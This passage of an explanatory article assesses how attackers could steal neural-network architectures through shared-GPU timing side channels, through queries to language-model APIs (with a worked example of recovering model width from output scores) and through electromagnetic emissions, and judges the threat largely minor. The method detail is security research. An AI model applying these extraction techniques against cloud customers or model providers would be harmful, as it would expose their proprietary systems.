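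The attacker also needs recordings of the candidate networks made under similar conditions. Matching the hardware is easy because anyone can rent the same type of virtual machine. Jin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's vGPU software also makes a victim's TLB traces more repeatable, because programs running under it got the same virtual addresses every time, whereas addresses normally change on each run as a security measure. The victim's framework and batch size are harder to guess. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained on recordings from one cloud and tested on another, accuracy fell to 72%.

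Other programs on the GPU add noise. If all six parts of an A10 are in use, the spy and the victim share it with four other virtual machines. Kim and colleagues tested at most three background programs, and an unexpected number of them cut the F1 score to about 50% in the worst case. Idle virtual machines would add little noise, and a remote desktop may be idle much of the time.

Attacks that need old drivers face a further obstacle on newer services. AWS requires NVIDIA driver version 18.4 or later on its fractional GPU machines. That version came out years after the restriction on performance counters, although the host still has to enforce the restriction.

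### Reported use outside research

There appears to be no public report of anyone using a shared GPU to steal a network's architecture outside research. Kim and colleagues kept their experiments on in-house machines to avoid affecting real customers. Jin and colleagues attacked across virtual machines, but they targeted a computer game and web pages, not neural networks.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The spy doesn't need to break into anything or change any files, and a victim would at most notice that the GPU had slowed down. Standard monitoring wouldn't help much. With time-slicing in Kubernetes, NVIDIA's DCGM-Exporter, which reports GPU activity to operators, can't attribute activity to individual containers. Google's service also collects figures only for the whole machine, and its measure of GPU use covers ten seconds at a time, during which Kim and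 colleagues' spy can take about 1,400 measurements.

A lack of interest could explain the silence equally well, since there are often easier ways to learn the same facts.

### What a stolen architecture is worth

Developers of open models publish the architecture along with the weights. Anyone can read a model's number of layers, width and number of attention heads from a short configuration file. Many companies fine-tune such a model, which means they continue training it on their own data. This changes the weights but usually not the architecture.

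A fine-tuned model does almost the same work on the GPU as the original. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues' classifiers still recognised networks after the training data changed, so a spy process might recognise the base model without having seen the fine-tuned version before. By the same reasoning, it couldn't distinguish two products built on the same base model.

In such cases, an attacker can realistically hope to learn which base model the product uses. A competitor could learn that a supposedly original product is a modified open model, or a developer could discover that someone is breaking its licence terms. An attacker could also download the base model, look for inputs that make it misbehave and try them on the product. But the attacker wouldn't have the fine-tuned weights or the company's data, which are probably worth more than the choice of base model.

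Closed developers treat architecture as a secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size and design, citing competition and safety. A competitor who knew the number of layers, the width and the number of experts could estimate how much the model costs to run and avoid some expensive experiments. No published attack has recovered these details of a closed developer's model by sharing its GPU, and for the reasons above, an attacker would rarely have the chance to try.

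An unusual network from a smaller company is a better target. Suppose a firm develops its own image network for inspecting factory parts and trains it on half an L4. The design may be original, and the firm may share the GPU with strangers. But time-slice measurements wouldn't reveal an original design, and an attack like Leaky DNN would need access to the performance counters.

### Querying the model

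Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an ordinary customer could find the width of a closed model by sending it queries. In its last step, a language model turns a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than d, so the scores can't all vary independently.

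Suppose that a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. If the two numbers are a and b, the scores might be

a·(1, 0, 2, 1) + b·(0, 1, 1, 3)

Three queries could then give:

- a = 1, b = 1: (1, 1, 3, 4)
- a = 2, b = 1: (2, 1, 5, 5)
- a = 3, b = 2: (3, 2, 8, 9)

The third list is the sum of the first two. However many queries the attacker sends, every new list is a combination of two earlier ones, which shows that the width is 2. For a real model, the attacker collects several thousand lists and calculates how many are independent.

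Commercial services didn't return complete lists of scores, so the researchers reconstructed them with a feature that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. For less than $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

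Calculating a model's size requires its number of blocks as well as its width. By the formula N ≈ 12·L·d², a model with a width of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion weights with 24 blocks and 2.4 billion with 48. If the width is known, a spy that could count the blocks would provide the other number. Even so, the query attack recovered an exact dimension of closed commercial models, which no spy on a shared GPU has done.

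### Measuring from nearby

Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Their method, ModelSpy, works from up to 6 metres away and through walls. It relies on the strength of the emissions, which varies during inference in a pattern that depends on the architecture. The researchers used the link between these emissions and activity inside the GPU to adapt ModelSpy to new architectures with less training. On five high-end consumer GPUs, ModelSpy divided the signal into layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated hyperparameters with 94.0%.

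This attack reconstructs the architecture, though the result may contain errors. If the 94% accuracy applied to each layer independently, the attacker would get all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 right about 45% of the time. The reconstructed networks still performed about as well as the originals and made adversarial attacks more effective.

The method is more practical against a GPU in an office or a car than against one in a data centre, where an attacker would have to get past the guards and separate the target's signal from those of many nearby GPUs.

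| Route | What researchers recovered | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timing on a shared GPU | The name of a known network | A program on the victim's GPU |
| Queries | The width and last layer of commercial language models | A customer account and a service that reveals enough about its scores |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Layers and hyperparameters | A receiver within about 6 metres |
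| Published files | The complete architecture | The name of the open model |

### Is the threat serious?

Jin and colleagues think the risks of shared GPUs have received too little attention. Their attacker needs only an ordinary rented virtual machine on the victim's GPU. Microsoft describes the division of its A10s as a "strong, hardware-backed security boundary", but Jin and colleagues give that service as an example of a possible target, and they developed their method on an A10. Kim and colleagues warn that developers could lose proprietary models and that cloud providers could suffer disruption and reputational damage. NVIDIA told them that such leaks are hard to remove without slowing the GPU, so the problem will probably last. Providers are also selling fractions of more types of GPU, including for language models.

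NVIDIA has treated the leaks as a limited problem. It gave the 2018 flaw a low severity score and concluded in 2025 that Jin and colleagues' finding was not a bug, though it said newer GPUs would isolate their TLBs better. Customers with sensitive work can use separate partitions, confidential computing or whole GPUs. Kim and colleagues' attack identified only published networks, which is another argument for considering the threat minor.

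For network architectures, the evidence favours the second view. The spy has to find the right GPU and the right neighbour, and would probably learn only the name of a model that anyone can download. The first view is more convincing for other kinds of data. Jin and colleagues identified web pages on virtual desktops with up to 91% accuracy and detected hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. Remote desktops are one of the main uses of fractional GPUs, and someone's browsing is private even though the web pages are public.
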